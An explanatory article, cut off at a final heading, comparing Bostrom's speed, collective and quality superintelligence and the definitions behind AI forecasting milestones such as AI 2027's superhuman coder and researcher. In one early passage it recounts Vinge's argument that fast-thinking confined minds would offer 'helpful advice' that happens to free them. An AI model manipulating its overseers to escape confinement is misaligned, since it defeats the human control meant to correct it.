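# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence in Forecasts of AI Beyond Human Researchers

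## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, distinguished three forms in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence could think an ordinary engineer's thoughts, but enormously faster. A collective superintelligence could be a million software copies of that engineer working together on one problem. A quality superintelligence could have ideas that no engineer would have reached. Forecasts of AI systems that surpass the best human researchers usually blend the three.

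*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It also questions whether collective superintelligence is a separate form, because working as a group seems more like a way to get faster or better results than a distinct way of being intelligent.

### Bostrom's three forms

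A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so a human with enough time could have all the same thoughts. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software simulation of a brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed equal nearly six years of human thinking, which is about how long a thesis takes. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

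When a mind speeds up, the rest of the world does not. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope in part by being very small or by living in a virtual world. The drawback is serious for AI research, because experiments would still run at the speed of the outside world.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current mind or organisation. Bostrom's examples of lesser collectives include firms, work teams, academic communities and countries. They do well on problems that people can split into parts, pursue in parallel and check separately. For example, different engineers work on different components of a space shuttle, and different staff run different branches of a hamburger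 chain. A collective improves when it gains members or organises its existing ones better.

Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the organisations of the early twenty-first century, and he grants that present-day humanity comes close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* found it odd to expect anything special to happen at a threshold that moves with whatever groups already exist. The complaint seems fair, but the definition usefully implies that a few thousand competent workers are not a collective superintelligence, because large firms already employ that many.

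A powerful collective can still lack good sense. Bostrom imagines a huge, efficiently coordinated body of knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who get a few big questions entirely wrong and end in total collapse. Human groups also lose effort because their members want different things. A group of near-identical programs with a common goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid that loss.

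Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and whose thinking is vastly better in quality. He explains the difference in quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have some mental faculty with people who lack it. A system with faculties that humans lack could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, even if it were no faster than they are at the work they can do.

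Bostrom admits that nobody can see clearly which problems would require a quality superintelligence, but he describes them in general terms. Their parts depend on one another in complicated ways, their solutions cannot be verified one step at a time, and they may require concepts too deep for present-day humans to find or use. He suggests that some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough fit this description. Philosophy may too, and he likens its most celebrated practitioners to dogs walking on their hind legs. A speed superintelligence could perhaps solve such problems, but a loosely connected collective might fail unless it first made itself more intelligent. Bostrom also holds that each of the three forms could eventually bring about the others.

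Quality is harder to quantify in forecasts than speed or collective size. Speed has a unit and copies can be counted, so "30 times faster" and "30 times as many" have plain meanings. Quality has no such scale, and *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by some factor would mean, and that there are different ways to improve it.

### Vinge's dog and Chalmers's two explosions

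The contrast between faster and better thinking is older than Bostrom's book. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) drew it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, while explaining why he doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called this fast-thinking kind of mind weakly superhuman.

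For Vinge, strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. He found it hard to say what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He evidently thought it would not, although he allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. This is an appeal to intuition, and he gave no argument that the gap between humans and machines would resemble the gap between dogs and humans. But he thought it was better to reason about the strong kind, and he complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind.

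Vinge's essay treats collectives as a route to superhuman intelligence, not as a separate category of it. He suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated two runaway processes. An intelligence explosion, an idea he takes from the statistician I. J. Good, begins when a machine becomes better than humans at designing machines. It designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a more intelligent one again. A speed explosion needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose that human-level AIs design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of work as they experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

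2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

On paper, speed passes every finite limit within four years, and the last designer is no cleverer than the first.

Chalmers notes that either explosion could happen without the other and that they work especially well together. In his combined example, each two years of the designers' own time yield a machine that is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent. It is worth following the sum a little way. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes sense of "10%", and not quite four calendar years have passed. Without the doublings of speed, the same ten gains in intelligence would take twenty years. So the hurry comes entirely from speed. (Physics would cut the series off somewhere, as Chalmers says, though perhaps far beyond human level.)

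Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is no gain in intelligence, while Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast human-level mind as one form of superintelligence. This can mislead readers, because the two define their terms differently but do not disagree about any machine. In a footnote, Chalmers also mentions a third process, a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers, which he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. His account therefore includes all three of Bostrom's forms, each with its own runaway process.

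### How a laboratory turns ideas into better AI

Bostrom (2009), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably the main limit on the pace of civilisation. In an AI laboratory, the main limit could instead be computing power.

AI research proceeds in a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its training data. Engineers write the code, computers train a model that uses the idea, and somebody studies the result and decides whether to keep, alter or drop the change. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on a well-known AI forecast, stresses that training is expensive, so researchers are constantly limited in how many experiments they can run. The computing power available for these experiments is called *experiment compute*. It is separate from the computing power that runs any AI systems the laboratory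 uses as researchers.

Some people at the big laboratories are well known for being better than their colleagues at picking useful experiments. This skill is called *research taste*, and it includes drawing the right conclusions from the results. Second Thoughts observes that the process is unreliable even with good taste, so an AI could in principle have better taste than any human.

Forecasts of AI research usually use taste to represent quality, but taste is narrower than what Bostrom meant. Better thinking also helps within each task, not just in choosing which experiments to run. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step, so the job takes four times as long.

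The loop produces better software, and forecasters often express the gain in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how this measure entered forecasting. An earlier report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into the equivalent of extra training compute. Later models added a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and so speeds up software improvement.

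The *progress multiplier* measures the strength of that feedback. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, defines it as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed with human researchers alone. If a laboratory uses AI to make in one year the software advances that its human staff alone would have made in five, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier reflects only the laboratory's output, so very fast but mediocre AI researchers might produce the same figure as a few brilliant ones.

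A *software intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop limited to software. Better software would make better AI researchers, who would improve the software even faster, so progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware.

Each of the three forms acts on a different part of this cycle. Speed superintelligence shortens the time spent thinking, coding and reading results. Collective superintelligence uses extra copies to do more of that work at once. The better judgment of a quality superintelligence affects which experiments get computing time and what the laboratory learns from them. None of the three increases the number of computers available for experiments.

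### Three laboratories

Suppose a research group has 100 people and a fixed supply of experiment compute, and suppose that its typical training run takes a week.

In the *fast laboratory*, the same 100 people think and type 30 times faster, so a calendar month holds two and a half years of their working lives. When each step depends on the one before, as in tracking down a bug or working through a proof, they finish in a day what used to take a month. But the training run still takes a week, which feels like seven months to them. They have no more runs than before, and their research taste is the same. They have much more time to think between results, but whether this would improve their choices is a hard question.

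The *large laboratory* has 3,000 people of the same ability working at the ordinary pace. In a year it supplies the same number of hours of thought as the fast laboratory. It can develop 30 times as many ideas side by side and assign people to long shots that a smaller group would never get to, but a chain of reasoning that takes one person a month still takes a month. It is also much harder to coordinate, because 100 people form 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, while 3,000 people form about 4.5 million. Most of those pairs never need to speak, but somebody has to make sure that dozens of people aren't testing the same idea.

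The fast laboratory and the large laboratory both do 30 times as much thinking per experiment as before, so each has a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of thinking. People in the large laboratory experience this as a long queue for the machines, while people in the fast laboratory experience it as a long wait for each result.

The *laboratory with better taste* keeps its 100 people and its ordinary pace, but they choose far better experiments. A week-long run still takes a week, and the number of runs doesn't change, but more of them succeed and the successes bring larger improvements. The staff also abandon dead ends sooner because they read the results correctly. This laboratory directly gets more out of each unit of experiment compute, which the other two can do only if their additional thinking leads to better choices. Its weak point is engineering, since a superb idea that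 needs three months of programming still takes three months to build.

None of these groups is superintelligent by Bostrom's standards. A 30-fold speedup is small compared with his 10,000-fold one, a staff of 3,000 is just a big organisation, and excellent taste in one field falls well short of a mind that is vastly better in general. The example shows the direction of each change separately, at a scale readers can picture.

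Real AI systems advance in speed, numbers and quality together. *Superintelligence 5* lists advantages of digital minds from Bostrom's chapter, including components about ten million times faster than neurons, cheap duplication, and software that its makers can edit. Faster components favour speed, duplication favours numbers, and editing is one way to change how well the system thinks. Published milestones often combine these gains. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's forecast matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies.

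When a forecast combines speed, collective and quality superintelligence, it is easy to lose track of which one a claim depends on. For example, a forecast might claim that AI will fit a decade of software progress into one year. If that claim depends on faster thinking, a serious objection is that a training run still lasts a week. If it depends on the number of AI copies, the objection is that they have to queue for experiment compute and that the work is hard to divide. Neither objection has the same force if the claim depends on better research taste. Supporting that claim would require evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments, which can't be obtained by counting copies or measuring their speed.

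## Is better thinking different in kind from more thinking?

A forecaster who expects AI systems to gain mainly in speed and numbers has to decide whether those gains produce better judgment. If large enough gains always do, quality superintelligence is only a more convenient way to get the same results. But some ideas may be beyond human-level minds, no matter how fast those minds run or how many work together.

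### Animals, missing faculties and a chess champion

Bostrom argues for a difference in kind by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than people do, yet they have no complex language and can hardly plan ahead. Large numbers don't close the gap either. Ants live in big, well-ordered societies, while small and isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities. Bostrom concludes that much of the human advantage comes from particular features of the brain, and he sets the bar for quality superintelligence accordingly: it would surpass human thinking by at least as much as human thinking surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. (He grants in a note that an isolated band may owe its language and tools to a much larger population in the past, so the example doesn't fully separate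 brains from numbers.)

Bostrom also considers people who lack a single faculty. Someone with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune, but is normal in most other ways. General intelligence evidently doesn't supply the missing ability, so he infers that the brain has specialised circuitry for it, and that there may be useful faculties which no human has. That seems reasonable, but it is less clear whether lacking a faculty makes a task impossible or only slow. A person with amusia could use a clumsy but accurate method, such as measuring the pitch of each note with a device, to work out whether two recordings contain the same tune.

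Vinge's example of a sped-up dog, which would probably gain no human insight from a thousand years of thinking, supports Bostrom's point about animals. The example is weak because hardly anyone disagrees about dogs, and animals could differ in kind from humans without a similar gap between humans and something smarter.

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland claim that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study chess for billions of years and never be as good as the top engines. They use the example in discussing how to measure progress in algorithms. One measure is how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old one. Another is how much more computing power the old algorithm would need to match the new one, but if the old algorithm resembles Carlsen, no amount may be enough.

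The claim is plausible if Carlsen studies first and then plays with an ordinary brain under normal time limits. It looks wrong if he may also think for billions of years during the game. Suppose that an engine examines 10 million positions a second and spends a minute on each move, and that Carlsen needs a whole day to work through one position by hand. He could follow the engine's program for one move in about 1.6 million years, and for a 60-move game in about 100 million years. Given enough paper, he could do this without any new insight into chess. The example therefore suggests a limit on what a human brain can learn through study, rather than on what a human can eventually calculate.

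### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that there is any such gap above humans. He holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other mind can understand. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is Turing-complete, which means that it can in principle run any program that any computer can run.
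2. Only speed and memory therefore limit which programs it can run. These limits are real. For some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the age of the universe would not be long enough.
3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
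4. Specialised brain hardware, say for love or mathematical insight, is no exception. Whatever a piece of brain does, it does by computing which signals to send, and an artificial device could compute the same signals.
5. So no concept is available to an artificial general intelligence, or to an alien, that is in principle unavailable to humans.

On this view animals do differ in kind from people, but there is only one such threshold and humans have already passed it. Deutsch gives the example of a dog stuck in a bush. The dog can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. He also guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. Vinge similarly remarks that a cleverly rewired dog might be a different matter. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog is therefore not evidence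 against Deutsch's view.

Deutsch's opponent, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This makes a limit on human understanding unsurprising, but it doesn't show that there is one. Deutsch concedes that no experiment could refute his theory. He asks anyone who declares something incomprehensible to explain why it is, as mathematicians can for undecidable propositions. That demand may be unfair because, as Bostrom notes, people may be unable even to conceive of the problems that lie beyond their minds.

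The third step of the argument is the weakest for forecasts, because it compares a machine with people who have added as much speed and memory as the machine has, while forecasts compare the machine with human researchers as they are. Patel objects that nobody can expand a brain so easily.

Memory may also limit which ideas a mind can hold. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that a limit on memory is in effect a limit on concepts, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. The human limit seems low. Bostrom reports that working memory holds about four or five chunks of information, and that people find it very difficult to learn categories whose logical definitions have just three or four terms. Someone can write down a longer definition and check cases one by one, but they may never learn to see at a glance which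 of a thousand cases deserves checking, an ability that makes up a good part of research taste in AI.

Being able to compute something also doesn't guarantee understanding it, because a person can follow rules for moving symbols without knowing what the symbols mean. Bostrom points out that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, the simple imaginary device that defines what computers can compute. With unlimited paper and time, this person could compute anything computable, but nobody would expect them to develop general relativity unaided. Similarly, Carlsen could work through the engine's program by hand without learning why its moves are good.

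Patel asks Deutsch whether adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, they could. He says they lack the right software, which for him includes the wish to learn and the ideas of a scientific culture. Patel replies that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, and Deutsch suggests that some feature of how adults treat children might be responsible. This is a weak answer, since he can't say what the feature is. But if he is right, software alone separates a theoretical physicist from someone who can't read the date on a driving licence, and better software is what AI developers are trying to produce. Deutsch's theory therefore allows enormous gaps in practice, even though it sets no absolute ceiling on human understanding.

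Deutsch's claim also covers fewer machines than it may seem to. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations. He would presumably not count a system that never chose its own goals as a general intelligence, and the universality argument puts no limit on how far such a system could outperform people.

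### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, what it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, what it can do by first building something better. He concludes that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they will eventually create any form of superintelligence, though they would take longer.

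The three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly. Other things being equal, speed is best for long tasks whose steps must happen in order, and a collective is best for work that its members can divide or that needs many perspectives. *Superintelligence 5* contains an argument that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, by trying the varied approaches one after another. Bostrom considers quality the most capable of the three "in some vague sense", and asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could write a book as good as *In Search of Lost Time*.

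A weaker mind can sometimes achieve indirectly what it can't do directly. Humans can't beat the best chess engines, for example, but humans built them. To do the same elsewhere, the weaker mind needs enough time and must be able to recognise success.

A large speedup gives a mind less usable time than it seems to. Vinge expected a fast human-like mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time at a million times human speed. Bostrom worries that such a mind might go mad or fall into a rut, and that a brain of fixed size would eventually have to forget one thing for every new thing it learned. AI designers might avoid these problems, but the work could still take a very long time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers, with no AI help and no extra hardware, would take to get from an AI vastly better than the best AI researchers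 to one vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million, though they thought the top of that range was probably too high. If the work would take anywhere near a million years, equal indirect reach makes little practical difference to anyone alive today.

Success is easy to recognise in chess, because a programmer who could never find the winning move can still see which engine wins. The same is true of much ordinary programming, where tests show whether the code works. Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that it is harder to judge whether research contributes substantially to its field, and they allow that the difference may be large enough to require new methods. As partial tests, they suggest that developers could ask an AI to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, or train it on data that stop six months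 ago and ask it to name the breakthroughs made since. Developers with ordinary research taste could use such tests to identify a system with better taste than their own. It is hard to think of equivalent tests for philosophy or grand strategy.

Even a patient mind with a perfect test for correct answers needs some way to decide what to try. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters. A machine that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵. Speed and copies can't close a gap of more than 100 orders of magnitude, so the mind has to narrow the search. Skill at narrowing it is a large part of what people mean by the quality of thinking. Only experiments can show how far repeated attempts can replace that skill on realistic problems.

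### Intelligence as a single scale

Some researchers treat intelligence as one continuous quantity, so that dogs, humans and superintelligences differ only in degree. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made this idea precise in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies each time with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

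The measure combines the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents for following Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits what they have seen.

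The formula has no term for time, so an agent that replies in a second and one that takes a century get the same score if they give the same replies. It also has no term for the agent's makeup, so a single mind and a million cooperating copies score the same if they choose the same actions. More speed or more copies raise the score only when they lead to better actions. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, the measure therefore directly captures only quality, which it reduces to a single average.

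An intelligence score that averages performance across environments can miss a lot. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An AI that gained a new kind of scientific insight, useful only in very complicated environments, might therefore barely improve its score. The score also depends on which reference computer one uses to measure program length.

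*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) criticizes Bostrom's book for treating intelligence sometimes as a single quantity, sometimes as the whole range of human abilities, and sometimes as skill in prediction and planning. Runaway self-improvement is easiest to imagine if intelligence is a single quantity, because separate abilities may have no common factor to increase. A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. It could, but there is no reason to expect them all to improve at the same pace.

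In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered what the inhabitants of a simulated world would experience if that world received increasing computing power. If their thoughts and surroundings sped up equally, they would notice nothing, except perhaps that the world outside was slowing down. If only a thinker sped up, it would have more time to reflect on each observation but would get less new information per hour of its own time. The fast laboratory described earlier is in this position, because its training runs still take a week. Hutter expects decisions to improve with the extra thinking time, though perhaps only up to a point, since the information is limited. Adding inhabitants would leave each individual's intelligence bounded, and he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

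Hutter says that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, but he finds it hard to distinguish clearly between speed and intelligence. Whether more thinking becomes better thinking depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and on simple, well-defined problems they can eventually find the best one. On realistic learning problems, they tend to level off before reaching it.

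Hutter also shows how much the apparent size of a gap depends on the scale. Legg-Hutter scores lie between 0 and 1, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 looks like a gain of 10%. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) turns the same rise into one from 10 to 100. Both scales rank all agents in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but that choice isn't mathematically required. A continuous scale also doesn't rule out differences in kind, because a score can rise smoothly while a particular problem goes from impossible to solvable.

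### Discoveries that humans would never make

The same dispute complicates AI 2027's progress multiplier, which compares progress with AI help to what humans would manage alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that AI systems will eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could have, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could have. For those discoveries the multiplier is infinite, and they weren't sure how to handle this. In their scenario the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading such a figure as a rough average over fields where it is 1,000, fields where it is much higher and fields where it is infinite.

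No standard average gives a multiplier of a million. Suppose an AI makes 100 discoveries, and humans would have taken 1,000 times as long to make 99 of them and would never have made the last. The arithmetic mean of the multipliers is infinite, and the median is 1,000. Averaging how fast humans would work relative to the AI, with "never" counted as zero, gives a multiplier of about 1,010. Getting a million requires assigning a finite number to "never", and that number almost entirely determines the answer. However, the forecasters say their story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000, and they have since replaced this forecast with a newer model.

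Whether the multiplier is ever infinite depends on what the human baseline includes. If the humans working without AI are never allowed to hand the research to a better mind, only their direct reach counts, and they may never make some discoveries. If they are allowed to eventually build such a mind and have it do the research, their indirect reach counts, and the wait is finite, though it could be extremely long. Deutsch would expect a finite wait in both cases, provided the humans could keep adding to their own speed and memory.

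## Which of the three do published AI milestones measure?

Forecasters who set a milestone above the best human researchers have to decide how fast, how numerous and how good the AI must be, and their dates depend heavily on that decision. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

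The word "superintelligence" can refer to different capabilities in different forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) applies it both to an AI that can take over AI research and to one that can do all digital work. He also warns that people are talking about different things. The milestones' full definitions are more informative, although some differ from their one-line summaries.

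### Thirty times as fast and thirty times as many

The lowest milestone in the AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 is the *superhuman coder*, or SC. A company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The tasks include building experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

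The quality requirement is higher than the summary's phrase "best human coder" suggests. Top coders specialise, and the agents must do equally well, on average, against other top coders with complementary skills. Hardly any person could do that, so the standard is in effect a composite of several people.

The speed requirement concerns how fast agents finish tasks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the agents needn't write or think 30 times as fast as people. An agent would qualify if it worked at ten times human speed and needed a third as many attempts, or if it worked at 60 times human speed and wasted half its effort. Some of the 30-fold speedup can therefore come from better thinking, and task speed alone doesn't show how much.

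The numbers requirement is partly a limit on how much computing power each agent can use. An AI that needs half of the company's computing power to run as 30,000 agents isn't an SC. If the company's computing power then grows tenfold and it hires nobody, the same agents need only 5% of it, and the AI becomes an SC without having improved.

A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) must do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers. The main ability it needs beyond those of an SC is research taste. Because coding is part of AI research, the first SC by definition can't arrive later than the first SAR, but the two could arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR or very close to one.

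A *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR) keeps both factors of 30 and raises only the skill. It must exceed the best researcher at the company by twice the gap between the best and the median. In April 2025 the unit was the value of a researcher's labour, on a scale of doublings. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. A SIAR must then be four doublings above the best, so its labour is worth 16 times as much, before anyone counts its speed or its copies. (The definition also calls this "2 doublings more", which comes to the same thing only if the best researcher is worth exactly four times the median.)

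The highest milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), extends the doubled gap to every cognitive task and compares the AI with everyone in a profession, not just the staff of one company. AI 2027 describes ASI as roughly a SAR for every cognitive task. This implies that the factors of 30 still apply, but the definition doesn't repeat them, and the one-line summary mentions only skill.

The first milestone, SC, therefore sets all the requirements for speed and number of copies. The later milestones, up to ASI, only require the AI to think better and in more fields.

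### How the superhuman AI researcher changed

AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast, rewrote these definitions in December 2025. The first milestone is now the *Automated Coder*, or AC. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI project could replace all its human coders with it, give it 5% of the project's computing power, and still move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

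An AI can reach the AC milestone through any mixture of speed, numbers and skill. A few hundred superb agents might be enough, as might a hundred thousand mediocre ones if the work divides well enough and they all fit within the 5%. An AC is also much weaker than an SC. AI Futures Project now summarises the SC as an AI as productive as a project whose coders are all as good as its best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. That equals the working hours of 900 coding staffs made up entirely of top coders, while an AC has to replace only one ordinary staff.

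The new SAR mainly tests research taste. To qualify, an AI must enable a present-day project to choose and interpret experiments as well as it would if all its human researchers were as skilled as its best one. The AI gets 1% of the project's computing power for this. It must also qualify as an AC, for which it gets a larger share, 5%, because companies currently put more human labour into coding than into choosing experiments.

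The December definition drops the factors of 30. A SAR still needs enough speed and enough copies to make a whole staff's research decisions, but it doesn't have to outpace that staff. The company with 1,000 researchers would have a SAR by this definition if it could run 1,000 copies of an AI at human speed, each with the taste of the company's best researcher, and if the AI could also replace the coders. The April definition would require 30,000 copies, each running at 30 times human speed.

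A system that met the April definition would almost certainly pass the December test too. It could run 30,000 agents on 5% of the company's computing power, so it could run 6,000 on 1%, each 30 times as fast as the best human. SAR now refers to an easier achievement, and anyone who compares SAR forecasts from early 2025 with later ones has to allow for the change.

The change fits AI Futures Project's expectation that better research taste will drive most of any software intelligence explosion, since further gains in coding matter less and less once a project runs short of compute for experiments. If that is right, a milestone for taste alone is more useful than one that also requires speed and numbers.

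A third version of the SAR appeared in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This plain-language version is easier to picture, but it isn't quite the same test. It is harder in one respect, because it compares AI researchers with the best humans in the world instead of the best at one company. But speed and numbers count again, because a company making this choice would care about total results and might prefer AI researchers with middling taste if they were fast and plentiful enough.

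The definition of a SIAR also dropped its factors of 30 in December 2025, and its unit of skill changed from the value of labour to standard deviations. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR must be about 9.3 above it. Under a normal distribution, only about one researcher in 100 billion billion would be that good, so AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from endless parallel Earths. The computing budgets are the same as for a SAR, so only the required quality is higher.

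The last two milestones cover more than AI research. A *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) has to match or beat the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. To make this testable, AI Futures Project imagines giving the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though it only has to be able to fill any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

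The summary and the test don't match well. An AI can replace most accountants without being as good as the best accountant, so a system of ordinary professional ability might pass the test but fall well short of the summary. The test also includes a substantial requirement about numbers, which the summary doesn't mention. Lifland and colleagues use both descriptions in their November update, referring in one place to an AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another to an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

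ASI in the December version is the same job test at a far higher standard, in which the AI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. The median is defined as if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the profession. Without this adjustment, the milestone would depend on who enters each field. If a profession admits only very able people, its median member is close to its best, so the AI would have to exceed the best by only a small margin.

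### Thirty copies of an average researcher

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts its forecast from a milestone called ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). A company reaches ASARA when it can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AIs.

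"Equally capable" means that the AIs are, on average, as good as the existing staff, which is a much lower standard than matching the best researcher in the field. ASARA therefore does not require above-human quality. The paper is a little imprecise about this. Its discussion of results describes the starting systems as a match for top human experts, but a footnote explains that the definition requires only parity with the average.

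ASARA separates speed, numbers and quality more cleanly than the other definitions. Its speed is thinking speed, so an AI can't reach the 30x speed by planning better, and its quality stays at a level the company already has. Davidson and Houlden consider it roughly equivalent to AI 2027's superhuman coder, which would be better at coding and perhaps a bit worse at coming up with ideas. That equivalence is good enough for comparing forecasts, but the two are similarly useful because of different mixes of abilities.

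Davidson and Houlden measure skill by rank to compare ASARA with a SIAR. They guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, so moving from the median to the top improves the rank a thousandfold. Twice that gap on a logarithmic scale is a millionfold improvement. If the gap is measured in standard deviations instead, a SIAR's skill is about 100 million billion times rarer than that of a one-in-a-thousand researcher. Both calculations use twice the gap but give very different results, so the choice of scale matters far more than the number two.

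A milestone can also be defined without speed, numbers or quality, by how much output would fall if the humans left. Cotra calls AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. Her earlier milestone, *adequacy*, is reached when removing all the humans from some sector would no longer stop its output entirely. Farming has never met this standard, because no combination of ploughs and harvesters can grow food without people.

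Cotra's test differs from the one for an Automated Coder (AC) because an AI can be better than the people it works with long before they stop being useful. Suppose that humans alone make one unit of progress a month, AI alone makes two, and both together make four. The company would rather give up its humans than its AI, so the AI passes a test like the one for an AC. But firing the humans would cut progress from four units to two, a loss of 50%, so the AI fails Cotra's test.

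### A standard based on groups

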